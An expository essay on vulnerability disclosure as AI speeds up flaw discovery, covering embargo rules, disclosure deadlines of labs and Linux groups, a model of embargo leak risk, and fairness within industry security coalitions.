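SC Media reported that Athena, Chainguard's coalition, plans to build hardened versions before public disclosure. This could mean that Athena will build a fixed libparcel during the embargo and release it when the embargo ends, as every distributor on linux-distros does. It could also mean that Athena will give customers the new version during the embargo, as Chainguard did with PHP.

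Giving customers the patch early would reveal the flaw. A model can work through hundreds of changes quickly, so putting the fix in a large routine update may no longer hide it well, as it might have when people had to read the differences themselves. Athena should therefore commit to holding its builds until the maintainers publish, unless they agree to an exception.

Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, runs the Critical Defense Program. According to its *Frontier AI*, software makers, AI laboratories, open-source projects and medical device makers in the program share secret vulnerability details with the company. The company uses them to write "virtual patches", rules that let its customers' network equipment block an attack before it reaches the vulnerable machine. In return, it gives the software makers anonymised data about attempts to exploit their products.

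This would suit the hospital, because a filter that blocks malformed libparcel files could protect the scanner from the day the flaw becomes public until the manufacturer supplies a fix three months later. The protection would be incomplete, because the filter can't stop a file that arrives on a memory stick or in encrypted traffic that it can't read. But it could be the only protection for a machine that may never get a proper update. Maintainers could also use the attack data during an embargo to learn that others already know about the flaw.

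A filter can still reveal the flaw. A rule that blocks only files with one particular defect practically describes that defect. A broader rule, such as one that blocks every file that departs from the standard format, reveals much less but also stops some harmless files. An attacker who buys a firewall may be able to extract the rule from it, or send it thousands of test files and see which ones it stops. A rule stored on the security company's own servers is harder to extract, though an attacker can still probe it from outside. A well-designed filter probably reveals less than a fixed version of the software, but a careless one could be worse than no filter.

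The other objection is that these products sell priority, which is true in the sense that paying customers are protected sooner. Palo Alto Networks says a software maker that joins can build trust with customers. Broadcom said in the same post about PHP that it had privately released patches that week to its "most critical digital infrastructure customers", but it did not name the software.

Whether it is wrong to sell early protection depends largely on whether the sale makes anyone else less safe. If a hospital buys a filter that reveals nothing about the flaw, hospitals without one are no worse off. But if a bank buys an early build that reveals the flaw, everyone who didn't pay is at greater risk. They are also at greater risk if a vendor asks for a longer embargo because its early protection sells well. Whether money should buy a place in a programme at all is a separate question of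 fairness.

A maintainer who is asked to share a flaw with a security company could require the company to write its filter so that it reveals as little as possible about the flaw, to report attacks immediately, and to have no say over the release date. The maintainer should also offer the same details to competing companies that can protect a similar number of users and keep the secret equally well, so that a hospital's safety doesn't depend on which firewall it bought.

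## How long reports stay confidential

Suppose Akrites has confirmed the libparcel flaw and told the two volunteers. Akrites wants to publish the flaw in 30 days, and the volunteers want 90. One distributor that needs the patch never keeps a flaw confidential for more than a week. They have to agree on a publication date and on what to do if the flaw becomes public before then.

### How an embargo begins, changes and ends

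CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon that developed VINCE, has written rules for this as part of Vultron, its protocol for coordinated disclosure. CERT/CC's *Embargo Management Process Model* puts every case in one of five states:

| State | What it means | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody has proposed an embargo | Somebody proposes one |
| Proposed | A date is on the table | The others accept it, reject it or propose another |
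| Active | The participants have agreed on a date | Somebody proposes a new date, or the embargo ends |
| Revise | A new date is on the table, and the old one still applies | The others accept or reject the new date, or the embargo ends |
| Exited | The embargo is over | Anyone may publish |

A project's published default embargo counts as a proposal. If the project has no default and the reporter doesn't name a date, there is no embargo.

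When two sides want embargoes of different lengths, the shorter one takes effect at once and the longer one becomes a proposed revision. CERT/CC's *Default Embargoes* justifies this by treating an embargo as a series of one-day agreements. Akrites wants 30 days and the volunteers want 90, so they agree on each of the first 30 days and disagree only from day 31. The volunteers can accept 30 days and use that time to ask for more, but if they hold out for 90 they may end up with no embargo at all. The rule favours the side that wants to publish sooner, usually the reporter, who already knows about the vulnerability and doesn't have to share it.

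The 30-day embargo stays in force during any discussion of an extension, and also if Akrites refuses one. Under CERT/CC's *Embargo Principles*, every embargo needs an exact end date and time, and should last between a few days and a few months. Participants may not keep extending it to delay publication indefinitely.

CERT/CC's *Adding Participants to an Embargoed Case* recommends that the distributor, which joins later, accept the existing embargo before anyone sends it the report. It may then ask for a different date. If its one-week limit on embargoes is firm, the other participants can wait until the final week of the embargo to tell it, or leave it out. CERT/CC recommends similar caution with organisations known to leak.

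Vultron also helps if Akrites and Athena hold reports of the same flaw with different embargo dates. It allows only one active embargo per case, so the earlier date would normally apply. But the two programmes would first have to discover that they were working on the same flaw.

An embargo must end immediately if information about the flaw becomes public. CERT/CC's *Early Termination* says that an embargo should also end early if attackers are using the flaw or have a working exploit, and that it may end if attackers know the technical details. The participants may also publish once enough vendors are ready, even if others are not. If every distributor had a fixed libparcel and the scanner maker needed two more months, the group would have to weigh the many users who could update against the hospitals that couldn't. CERT/CC lists market share, the supply chain and public safety among the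 things to consider, but gives no formula.

Embargoes are not legally binding. Under Vultron, an embargo is a social agreement that any participant can leave at any time. Those who leave should still keep the flaw secret, and the embargo continues for everyone else. The main penalty for breaking an embargo is that others may refuse to share the next flaw. This matters to a distributor that needs early notice every month, but much less to a researcher who reports one flaw a year.

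### Three sets of deadlines

Vultron lets participants decide how many days a report stays confidential, and they have usually started from 90. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic announced that it would cut its limit from 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws, and to 45 for all others, starting with flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains in *AI找漏洞太快* (2026) that the old limit was based on the assumption that a flaw could stay private for a long time and that two researchers would seldom find the same one.

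GNOME, which makes desktop software for Linux, cut its confidentiality limit from 90 days to 30 in August 2026. GNOME argues in *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking* that the shorter limit would probably have suited it even without AI. Outside contributors sometimes fix a flaw once it has a CVE identifier, and the longer limit delayed those fixes. Google's Project Zero is moving more slowly, to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028, according to *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026).

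Two AI laboratories and the linux-distros mailing list take quite different approaches:

| | Anthropic, from January 2027 | OpenAI | linux-distros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual limit | 30 or 45 days | None; OpenAI normally waits for consent | 14 days, preferably under 7 |
| Start of the clock | The report to the maintainer | No clock | The first message to the list |
| Extra time | 14 days if the maintainer is making progress | Case by case | None under the rules |
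| Flaw under attack | 7 days, and 7 more on request | OpenAI may publish without consent | No separate limit |
| Maintainer doesn't reply | Outside coordinator after 15 days, then publication at the deadline | OpenAI may publish or tell a body such as CISA | Reporters should normally contact the maintainer before the list |
| After the fix | Full technical details 30 days later | No set delay | Enough detail at once for others to fix the flaw; exploit code may follow within 30 days |

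Suppose Anthropic reports the libparcel flaw, rated high, on 4 January 2027. If the volunteers haven't replied by 19 January, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. If there is still no fix, it can publish on 3 February, or on 17 February if the volunteers are making progress and ask for more time. If they release a fix on 25 January, Anthropic would normally hold back the full technical details until 24 February, to give users time to install it.

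A firm deadline puts pressure on a company that would otherwise ignore a report. It helps less when two volunteers don't have time to write a fix, because it can expose their users before one exists. Anthropic makes some allowance for this. It can adjust deadlines for unusually complex repairs, and it usually accepts the maintainer's severity rating, so volunteers who rated the libparcel flaw as medium would get 45 days. The PHP2Shell fixes came out 58 days after Wiz reported the flaws, so a strict 30-day limit would have made the flaws public while every server was still vulnerable.

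凤凰网 also reports a transitional rule for unpublished high-severity and critical flaws that were already past the old 90-day deadline. Maintainers get another 30 days, and on 1 January Anthropic will begin publishing the flaws that remain unfixed.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no deadline for publication. OpenAI usually publishes only with the explicit consent of the vendor or maintainer. It makes exceptions if, for example, attackers are using the flaw, nobody responds, the vendor isn't working on it diligently, or publication is essential to protect OpenAI, its users or the public interest. These exceptions could allow OpenAI to publish after a week. OpenAI could also keep a report confidential for a year if the vendor withheld consent but seemed to be working diligently on a fix.

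This flexibility suits difficult repairs, but it makes planning harder for everyone else. Without a fixed date, the scanner maker can't schedule its update and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI is late. OpenAI wrote the policy months before it launched Daybreak. It could keep most of the flexibility and still agree on an exact date in each case, as Vultron requires.

The 14-day limit on linux-distros is much less strict than it looks, because Openwall expects reporters to have a fix ready, or nearly ready, before they write to the list. The Linux kernel's security team starts its confidentiality period only when a robust fix exists, and normally releases the fix at once. Its documentation allows a delay of up to 7 days, or exceptionally 14, and only to arrange testing and large-scale updates. Someone who writes to both groups too early can therefore reach the linux-distros limit before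 the kernel team's period has started.

In practice, linux-distros embargoes are short. Openwall recorded 44 between January and July 2025, averaging 7.2 days. The longest lasted just over 20 days, so the list's embargo limit isn't absolute.

### What Glasswing partners may share

The companies in Project Glasswing started under confidentiality terms stricter than an embargo, in agreements they signed when they joined in April 2026. Anthropic told Reuters that there was never a specific "Glasswing NDA" (non-disclosure agreement), but that partners had asked for confidentiality at the outset and the agreements included it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. Anthropic didn't explain why they had asked, but a bank, for example, would presumably not want its customers or attackers to learn that a powerful new model had found vulnerabilities in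 its systems.

Partners had to keep their findings inside the programme and pass them to Anthropic. This rule protected the partners, but other users of the same software had to wait for Anthropic to act. ITPro pointed out that this arrangement could have become a bottleneck as the number of findings grew.

In May, Anthropic relaxed the terms to let Glasswing partners disclose their membership and share findings, tools, best practices and code at their own discretion (Quartz, 2026, citing Reuters). The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* lists the permitted recipients, including security teams at other companies, industry bodies, regulators, other government agencies, open-source maintainers, the media and the public.

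Partners must still follow responsible-disclosure norms. The Next Web takes these to include allowing reasonable time for a patch and limiting details that would help an attacker. But these norms leave room for disagreement. Suppose a partner bank finds the libparcel flaw and wants to warn ten other banks before the volunteers have a fix. The new terms let the bank decide, but the volunteers might reasonably object to ten more organisations knowing about the flaw. Under Vultron, each of the ten banks would at least have to accept the embargo before seeing the report.

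The change was still an improvement, because a partner that finds a flaw in someone else's code needs to be able to tell the people who can fix it, without asking Anthropic to tell them.

### The odds that a secret lasts

CERT/CC's principles warn that an embargo is more likely to fail if it involves more people or lasts longer. A simple model can put numbers on this and add the risk of rediscovery. Let n be the number of parties that know the secret, l the chance that any one of them leaks it on a given day, and r the chance that an outsider finds the flaw that day. The chance that the secret survives T days is then:

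P = exp(−(nl + r)T)

The formula comes from multiplying together the chances that the report stays confidential on each day. For example, if l = 0.0002, each party leaks once in 5,000 days on average, and if r = 0.005, an outsider finds the flaw after 200 days on average. With 20 parties and 90 days, (20 × 0.0002 + 0.005) × 90 = 0.81, so the chance that the report stays confidential for the whole period is exp(−0.81), or about 0.44.

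| Parties | 14 days | 30 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93% | 85% | 62% |
| 20 | 88% | 76% | 44% |
| 50 | 81% | 64% | 26% |

On these numbers, shortening the embargo helps more than telling fewer parties. If 20 parties publish after 30 days instead of 90, the chance of keeping the flaw secret until then rises from 44% to 76%. Cutting the group to two but keeping the 90-day embargo raises it only to 62%, because outsiders can still find the flaw. Leaks become a larger risk than outside discovery only when more than 25 parties know about the flaw.

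Telling distributors later also helps keep a report confidential. Suppose only Akrites and the volunteers know about it for the first 76 days, and 18 distributors join them for the last 14. The probability that the report stays confidential for all 90 days is then 58%, compared with 44% if all 20 had known from the start. The distributors lose little by waiting, since they can't package a fix that doesn't exist yet.

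In the model, leaks and rediscoveries are independent of one another and occur at constant rates, but neither assumption is quite true. The PHP secret held for weeks, then leaked shortly before the planned release. The release of a better AI model could lead several people to the same flaw in one week. Because many companies belong to several programmes, a single break-in could expose the same secret in more than one place.

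The model also assumes that every rediscovery ends the secrecy. But an honest second finder will usually report the flaw privately, as Anthropic did with the OpenSSL flaw that AISLE had already reported, so the flaw can stay secret. An attacker who finds it won't tell anyone, so the group may keep the report confidential without knowing that an attacker already has the same information.

The rediscovery rate, r, probably varies the most. If almost nobody else scans libparcel, r might be 0.0005, and 20 parties would have a 67% chance of keeping the secret for 90 days. For a busy part of the Linux kernel, r might be 0.05. A 90-day embargo would then have less than a 1% chance of holding, but a 7-day embargo would still have a 69% chance. A single deadline for all software will therefore be too long for some projects and too short for others.

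### The Copy Fail follow-up

A nine-year-old Linux kernel flaw called Copy Fail, found by the security firm Theori, became public in late April 2026. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim looked for similar flaws and found a set he called Dirty Frag. He told the kernel's security team on 30 April, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities*. Kuan-Ting Chen independently reported one of the flaws nine hours after Kim did.

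The plan was to reveal the details on 12 May, but kernel developers added a fix to the public code on 5 May. They often fix security flaws in the open without mentioning security, hoping nobody will notice one more change among so many. Brad Spengler, a security researcher who watches kernel changes, drew attention to the fix. Another researcher, who goes by SiCk, read it, worked out its purpose and published a working attack on 7 May.

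SiCk (2026), in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, says this was not a leak, because SiCk had no contact with anyone inside the embargo, didn't know about the 12 May date, and worked only from the public fix. At the request of the Linux distributions' maintainers, Kim then published everything before their patches were ready.

In a message quoted by Schaumann (2026) in *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)*, Kim wrote that the fix had accidentally opened another flaw, which lasted about nine days. The faulty fix was public two days before SiCk's attack appeared, so the rush after the embargo broke does not explain the mistake. The developers may have worked too quickly from the start, or too few people may have checked the change.

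Chen's report would be very unlikely at the illustrative value of r. If outsiders rediscover a flaw once in 200 days on average, the chance that somebody does so within nine hours is about one in 500. But Copy Fail had just drawn researchers to the same part of the kernel, so the rate was probably far above normal that week. Any well-publicised flaw could raise the rate for closely related flaws in the same way, so embargoes on those should be shorter.

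### Whether embargoes still work

Jeff Kaufman recounts the story of Chen's report in *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (2026) and sees it as evidence against both long embargoes and quiet public fixes. A flaw is less likely to stay secret for 90 days now that many groups scan the same software, and it is cheap to have a model read every code change that a person would have skipped.

Kaufman tested whether three leading AI models could identify the Dirty Frag fix as a security patch. All three did when given the full public record of the change. When given only the altered lines of code, one answered yes with certainty, one answered probably, and one answered probably not. Kaufman ran each test once, with no ordinary changes for comparison, and warns readers not to make much of the differences between models.

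Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, says that an attacker may need even less. Willison reported in August that Madhavapeddy's website began receiving suspicious requests within about ten minutes of developers sharing a patch for discussion. Automated scanners probe websites all the time, so the timing alone doesn't prove that somebody had read the patch. More worryingly, Madhavapeddy's own AI agents found the flaw from a rough idea of what it was about, and could have done so before the patch was public. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes his conclusion that "just the rumour of a security issue" seems to be enough.

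In *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead*, the security blogger jericho argues that the problem is old and that AI is making it worse. He cites a Windows flaw that at least six researchers found independently in 2009. He also cites an experiment in which AISLE gave eight small, cheap models the code containing a FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos. All eight detected the flaw. AISLE had already picked out the relevant code, which is a large part of the work, so the result doesn't show that a cheap model could have found the flaw unaided. It does support Madhavapeddy's point about hints, since a hint tells an attacker which code to examine.

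Embargoes also slow down repairs. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large open-source projects, wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) that the projects were receiving so many reports that they were breaking more embargoes by accident, and that developers were pasting secret reports into public AI services to save time. If reports were public from the start, many more people could help. Bachmeyer (2026), replying in the same discussion, added that secrecy can delay a patch, and that the delay brings no benefit if an attacker has used the same tool to find the same flaw.

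Stanley also passed on his colleagues' objections. They said that new information took about six months to reach the public models, longer than any of the projects' embargoes. They also said that searching with those models was slow and expensive, so saying that anyone could repeat a search was like saying that anyone could find any flaw with enough time and money. The second objection is weaker now than it was in April because models have improved so quickly, but it still partly applies to software that few people scan. Stanley decided to keep embargoes for cases that need them.

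Others defend embargoes. Red Hat, a large Linux distributor, argues that immediate disclosure gives attackers a period in which users have no defence. Copy Fail illustrates this, since several major distributors had no official update ready when it became public. Even a few days' notice could have helped them. In its announcement, GNOME calls the kernel's policy of treating AI-found bugs as public "pretty extreme" and unkind to maintainers, who may feel they have to drop everything to write a fix.

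Dirty Frag is weaker evidence against embargoes than it first appears. The embargo failed because the fix was public for a week while the flaw was supposed to be secret, not because somebody talked. SiCk's account doesn't mention AI. Anyone who read the code changes could learn about the flaw, while ordinary users had no warning and no update. Openwall normally treats a flaw as public once its fix is in public code, but it has made exceptions for recent kernel fixes. It allows these exceptions when a fix doesn't look like a security fix, but Kaufman's test suggests that it is becoming less safe to rely on such fixes going unrecognised.

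Keeping the fix private until the updates are ready, then publishing both with the advisory, would be safer. That is harder for the kernel, which has thousands of contributors and is developed in public, than for libparcel. But a project that can't keep a fix private should announce the flaw when it publishes the fix.

The joint programmes draw a different conclusion from the same facts. According to Saini, they argue for working in private because attackers can turn a published patch into an attack within hours. That risk is a good reason to have every update ready before the patch appears, but it doesn't justify a long embargo once the updates are ready, because each extra day gives someone else a chance to find the flaw.

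Kaufman favours very short embargoes that become shorter over time, because AI can speed up defenders as well. This is probably right once a fix exists, since distributors usually need no more than a week. Writing the fix is harder to speed up, and so is some of the paperwork. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying tool rclone, said in August that GitHub was taking three to four weeks to assign CVE identifiers, up from two or three days. A project with a 30-day deadline could spend most of that time waiting for an identifier, or publish without one, as rclone has done.

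A central team such as Akrites could help set better limits because it can see how often different people report the same flaw. Suppose it followed 100 secret flaws for 30 days and received a second, independent report of 14 of them. That would imply a daily rediscovery rate of about 0.005. The true rate would be higher, since attackers don't send in reports, but Akrites could still compare rates across kinds of software and publish the results. Bachmeyer suggests also using duplicates in individual cases, as a sign that it is time to drop the embargo and fix the flaw faster. For example, libparcel's volunteers would have good reason to bring the date forward if a stranger sent them the same finding on day 10 of a 30-day embargo.

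## Fairness among members and towards outsiders

During an embargo, some organisations know about a flaw and others don't. A bank that lends engineers to Akrites might learn of the libparcel flaw while those engineers are still checking it, whereas the hospital would hear when the public does. A programme has to decide whether members that give more should learn more, or learn it sooner. It also has to stop members from using shared reports against their competitors. It has obligations to non-members too, including the hospital and libparcel's two volunteers.

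### What Akrites members give and get

Each Akrites member lends one to ten engineers and pays a fee that depends on its tier. Infosecurity Magazine lists the tiers as Associate, General and Premier, each with "a level of benefits". Ericsson said at the launch that it was joining as a Premier member.

Neither the magazine nor the Linux Foundation has listed the benefits of each membership tier, so it is unclear whether any tier brings earlier or fuller access to reports. The benefits may be harmless, since the main benefit of premier membership in many Linux Foundation projects is a seat on the governing board. Selling early access would also conflict with the founders' warning, in Akrites' open letter, that every additional party holding an unpatched flaw makes a leak more likely. Akrites could settle the question by publishing the list of benefits.

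Even if the rules give members equal benefits, those that lend more engineers will probably learn more, unless the engineers keep their work confidential from their employers. Suppose the team has 100 engineers and assigns two of them at random to each flaw. A member that lent ten engineers would have someone working on 19% of the flaws, and a member that lent one would have someone on 2%. If the team handled 500 flaws a year, that would be about 95 flaws for the first member and 10 for the second.

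### Contribution or exposure

The best argument for rewarding contributors is that fixes to open-source software reach everyone, including companies that paid nothing. Suppose a response team costs $19 million a year, 19 members share the bill equally, and faster fixes save each of them $3 million. Every member is $2 million better off than it would be without the team. But a member that leaves while the others stay still saves the full $3 million. If enough members leave for this reason, the team closes. Early access would give them a reason to stay, because only members would get it.

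There is good reason to reward contributors, but early access is a poor reward. It is useful only while other people remain exposed, and each extra recipient raises the risk of a leak. Akrites could instead offer members a say in how it develops its tools, or more help with installing fixes. Openwall's linux-distros list has managed without giving priority to contributors. It sends each message to all members at once, however much of the list's work each has done.

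The alternative is to share safety information according to each organisation's exposure to harm. If the bank runs libparcel on one test server and the hospital runs it in 40 scanners, the hospital has the stronger claim, even though it has lent no staff to Akrites. But the hospital can't repair the scanners itself, so exposure shouldn't be the only criterion. The programme should arrange protection first for the organisations most exposed, and share the technical details with those that can write, deliver or install a fix.

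Akrites has partly accepted this. When it launched Akrites in June 2026, the Linux Foundation promised to work with critical infrastructure to get patches installed "before vulnerable systems can be targeted". It is unclear whether operators must be members to get this help. If they must, JPMorganChase would still qualify, but a small regional bank or a hospital would not.

### Why rivals might share

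Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) argue in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* that competitors can have good reasons to tell one another about security problems, and that fiercer competition can strengthen those reasons.

They model two firms that sell similar products. Each firm first chooses how much to invest in security and how much of its security information to reveal, from none to all. Then each sets its price. Revealing information is risky because a leak could frighten the firm's customers. But it also makes the rival's product more secure, so the rival sells more and can raise its price, which lets the firm that shared charge more too.

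In a simplified version of their example, a firm's leakage cost is g × s², where s is the share it reveals, and one firm's leaks don't affect the other's sales. Their condition for the best choice then becomes:

s = b₂dt / (4b₁g)

Here b₂ measures how readily customers switch between the firms when prices change, and b₁ measures how quickly a firm loses sales when it raises its price. The firm's investment in security is t, and d measures how much its information helps the rival. With b₁ = 1, d = 0.5, t = 1 and g = 0.25, a firm reveals 10% of its information if b₂ is 0.2 and 40% if b₂ is 0.8. If customers never switch, it reveals nothing, because it gains nothing from the rival's higher price.

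This is less reassuring than it sounds, because part of the reward for sharing is weaker price competition. Customers do get safer products, though, and Gal-Or and Ghose find that a public body trying to maximise welfare would want firms to share more than they choose to.

They also find that larger firms gain more from sharing, because each improvement applies to more sales. If that holds for Akrites, its largest members need the least persuasion to take part. Giving them reports earlier would reward the companies that already benefit most.

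The model fits Akrites only loosely because it concerns firms revealing their own security problems, which is more embarrassing than reporting a flaw in libparcel. It also depends on customers noticing the cooperation and trusting the firms more for it. If one firm's sharing reduced the other's sales, perhaps by making customers distrust the whole type of product, neither firm would share anything.

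Gal-Or and Ghose contrast their result with a 2003 model by Gordon and colleagues, which concentrates on costs. In one version of that model, firms that share information spend less on their own security, because each relies on what the other has learned. Akrites may be closer to that case, since few people choose a bank for lending engineers to an open-source project. Akrites' minimum of one engineer per member is a sensible precaution, because it doesn't rely on goodwill or on customers noticing who contributes.

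### When a company sells the warning

Rivals in a programme may share reports willingly with each other and still leave outsiders worse off. Kannan and Telang (2005), in *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?*, compared companies such as iDefense, which paid researchers for vulnerabilities and sold protection to subscribers, with the coordination centre now called CERT/CC, which paid researchers nothing and warned everyone for free.

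In the model, a researcher and an attacker race to find one flaw. If the researcher finds it first, the company warns its subscribers and then leaks the flaw, so that attackers can use it against everyone else. The leak makes a subscription more valuable. Users have different amounts to lose. A user of type θ loses θ² in an attack, and types are spread evenly from 0 to a maximum, m, so a few users have very large potential losses.

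Let K be the chance that the researcher finds the flaw first. A user subscribes if θ²K is more than the fee, f. The company's income from subscriptions, with the number of users set to 1, is:

income = f × (1 − √(f/K) / m)

Fee income is highest when the fee f is 4Km²/9. At that price, only the third of users with θ above 2m/3 subscribe. For every $100 that an attack on all users would cost, subscribers pay an average of $44 in fees and non-subscribers lose $30. If CERT/CC had received the same report, it would have warned everyone, and in the model users would have paid nothing and lost nothing.

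The payments encourage the researcher to work harder, and an attacker who expects to lose the race puts in less effort. Kannan and Telang find that this makes the paid service better for users than the free one only in a small range of cases, particularly when few researchers would report flaws for free. Stopping the company from leaking improves the result, but the paid service still beats the free one only under certain conditions. A publicly funded body that pays researchers and warns everyone always does better than the paid service.

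These results rest on four strong assumptions: there is one dominant company, it can leak without legal consequences, subscribers never pass on what they learn, and every report is genuine. The last assumption has become less realistic. Poireault notes that curl ended its paid reward scheme in January 2026 because it was receiving so many poor AI-generated reports. A public body that paid for findings today would need a large budget for checking them.

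No one has shown that any joint programme leaks flaws to attract members. But SC Media reported that Athena plans to build hardened versions before disclosure, which could create a weaker form of that incentive. Akrites is closer to the free service because it returns fixes to everyone, but it would move towards the paid service if a Premier fee bought earlier reports.

### Meltdown and Spectre

In 2017 a group of large companies decided who would hear early about two families of processor flaws, Meltdown and Spectre, which became public in January 2018. Both could let a program read data it should not have been able to see. Meltdown mainly affected Intel's processors, while Spectre affected nearly all modern ones. The danger was greatest for cloud companies, which run different customers' programs on the same machine.

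Google's researchers told Intel, AMD and Arm about Spectre on 1 June 2017, and other researchers found the flaws independently. Amazon, Microsoft and Apple were among the companies that had time to prepare before the planned announcement on 9 January 2018. On 2 January, The Register, a technology news site, reported a serious Intel flaw after people noticed unusual changes to the public Linux code. The companies published the details the next day.

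Many smaller cloud companies learned of the flaws only then. Several, including Scaleway, Packet and OVH, set up a shared chat channel to work out what to do. Their customers had been exposed to the same flaws as Amazon's, but their engineers had months less to prepare. It is unclear whether any customers moved to the larger companies as a result.

Among developers of free operating systems, FreeBSD's security team heard only in late December, and OpenBSD got no notice. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel maintainer, later complained that Intel had left out Debian and had kept the distributors it did tell from talking to one another. Those distributors therefore duplicated much of each other's work. CERT/CC, which coordinates cases like this, learned of the flaws when the public did. Its first advisory recommended replacing the processor, but CERT/CC soon changed this to installing updates.

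Intel told Congress that it had shared the information only with companies that could help protect users. That test is reasonable and close to the one OpenAI proposed after the PHP case. But a small cloud company could have protected its users too. Intel seems to have chosen companies partly because it already worked with them.

The companies kept the secret for seven months, and a much larger group might not have. But they could have reduced the unfairness without telling everyone in June. If each recipient leaks once in 5,000 days on average, telling 25 smaller cloud companies one week before publication would have added about a 3% risk of a leak. That small risk would have been worth taking to give them a week to prepare.

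### Maintainers who say no

The maintainers who criticised Akrites on the oss-security list in August 2026 worried more about losing control than about hearing about vulnerabilities late. Wheeler replied that Akrites would be "maintainer of last resort" only for packages with no active maintainer, correcting the rumour that it would override slow projects.

But Eli Schwartz, who had passed on the rumour, was also angry about a GNOME policy. According to Coopersmith's summary, GNOME's security team had decided to stop forwarding reports to projects that ban AI-generated content. Another participant argued that projects put their users at risk when they reject truthful reports. In a message that Perez quoted, Schwartz instead blamed the AI companies and other backers of the Linux Foundation. Schwartz wrote that exhausted volunteers had drawn "a moral line in the sand".

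A project that refuses AI-written reports may still have very active maintainers. On Wheeler's reading, which seems right, Akrites could not take over such a project, however serious the flaw. Akrites engineers could instead write the report themselves and explain how they had checked it. If the maintainers still refused, Akrites could offer the patch to distributors, which already modify the software they ship.

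Aaron Rainbolt gave the strongest defence of the last-resort role. He pointed to cJSON, a library for reading a common data format, which he described as unmaintained and full of flaws that AI had found. Every user would remain vulnerable unless somebody stepped in. He dismissed Shepherd's point about names and licences as "splitting hairs", because Akrites could rename its version. The Linux Foundation had already done this with Valkey, its copy of the Redis database.

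Rainbolt is right that a renamed version is better than no fix. But large cloud companies backed Valkey and could move their customers to the new name. Nobody would do that for the copies of libparcel inside hospital scanners. Rainbolt also suggested that a project could complain if Akrites used its name, but that is little help to a maintainer who has been in hospital for two months and doesn't know that Akrites has stepped in.

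Abandoned projects are a problem. In *weekend at bernies* (2026), Andrew Nesbitt looked for packages that still get millions of downloads a week but that nobody maintains. In *Dumb Ways for an Open Source Project to Die*, he calls the most common case a "ghost maintainer", whose last change was years ago and who no longer answers questions. Nobody has marked the project as closed, so a search for closed projects will miss it.

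Pipping's question about how many weeks make a maintainer inactive has no single answer, because a small, finished library may need no changes for years. A better test is whether anyone answers. Akrites could apply it like this:

| What Akrites finds | Active maintainer? | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody answers repeated messages through several channels | No | Give public notice without revealing the flaw, then publish a fixed version |
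| The maintainers are away for a month | Yes | Ask whether someone else can act for them |
| They are slow to fix the flaw | Yes | Offer an engineer |
| They think the flaw is harmless | Yes | Send the evidence and ask for a second opinion |
| They refuse AI-written reports | Yes | Have a person write the report |

A critical flaw is hard to handle when attackers are already using it and the project's maintainers are away. Waiting a month would be reckless. Akrites could give distributors a temporary patch under its own name, then let the maintainers keep, change or remove it when they return. This would protect some users without giving Akrites control of the project.

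Maintainers are also owed practical help, including money. The DropTimes reports that in March 2026 the Linux Foundation, OpenSSF and Alpha-Omega announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security. Split equally among the 680 projects to which Anthropic had reported flaws by November, the grants would give each about $18,000. That could pay for several weeks of a maintainer's time, but not for someone to be on call all year.

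### Safeguards against unfair advantage

The simplest safeguard is to tell comparable organisations at the same time. If Akrites gives one cloud company the libparcel patch a week early, every cloud company that can use it and keep it secret should get it the same day, whether or not it is a member. Hospitals could get a date and a filter at the same hour. A small company with no security staff might still fail the secrecy test, but it should be able to find out why and apply again.

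Engineers on loan need a different rule. Chainguard and RapidFort both belong to Akrites and sell hardened software, so their engineers could see unpublished flaws in packages that their employers repair and sell. Akrites could bar an engineer from working on a related commercial product until the flaw is public, and keep a record of who opens each report. The work restriction would be easy for Google but difficult for a company whose only suitable engineer also builds its product. Akrites could assign that engineer to flaws in software the company doesn't sell.

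Members should also agree not to trade on what they learn. News of a critical flaw can move a company's share price, and some members are banks with trading desks. Banks already have barriers between staff who hold confidential information and staff who trade, and they could apply these to engineers on loan. Even the appearance of a conflict of interest does damage. In November 2017, while the Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws were still secret, Intel's chief executive sold tens of millions of dollars of the company's shares. Intel said the sale was unrelated to the flaws but still had to answer questions about it.

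A ban on marketing would stop a member that learned of a flaw through Akrites from advertising that it had protected customers first. The ban would have to allow for companies that find the same flaw themselves. A company could prove that it had done so by registering a hash of its own report before opening the shared one. Once the flaw was public, members could still take credit for finding it or writing a fix.

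Small projects need free places. Libparcel, for example, would have to lend half its team to meet the minimum of one engineer. A free place should let the volunteers see every finding about libparcel, ask for an engineer and vote on rules that affect maintainers, but it needn't give them access to other projects' secrets. An industry body for hospitals could have a place on similar terms and represent thousands of organisations that can't spare an engineer. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Akrites will release its finished platform as open source. Outsiders could then run their own copy, though they would still need people to check the reports.

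These rules will be hardest to enforce against the members that contribute most. If one member lends ten engineers and the other 18 lend one each, the team would lose more than a third of its borrowed staff by expelling the largest contributor. Akrites should set the penalties before anyone breaks a rule, and let people whom no member employs decide when to apply them. The first penalty could be to cut off the offending member's early access to patches while its engineers finish their current cases.

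## Flaws in AI models and agents themselves

Libparcel's volunteers can repair their library by changing a few lines of code. AI products also contain ordinary code, and flaws in it can go through the ordinary process. In early 2025, for example, CERT/CC published a note on PyTorch Lightning, a package for training models, alongside notes on disk managers and other everyday software. The process works much less well for behaviour a model learned in training, because no particular line of code causes it.

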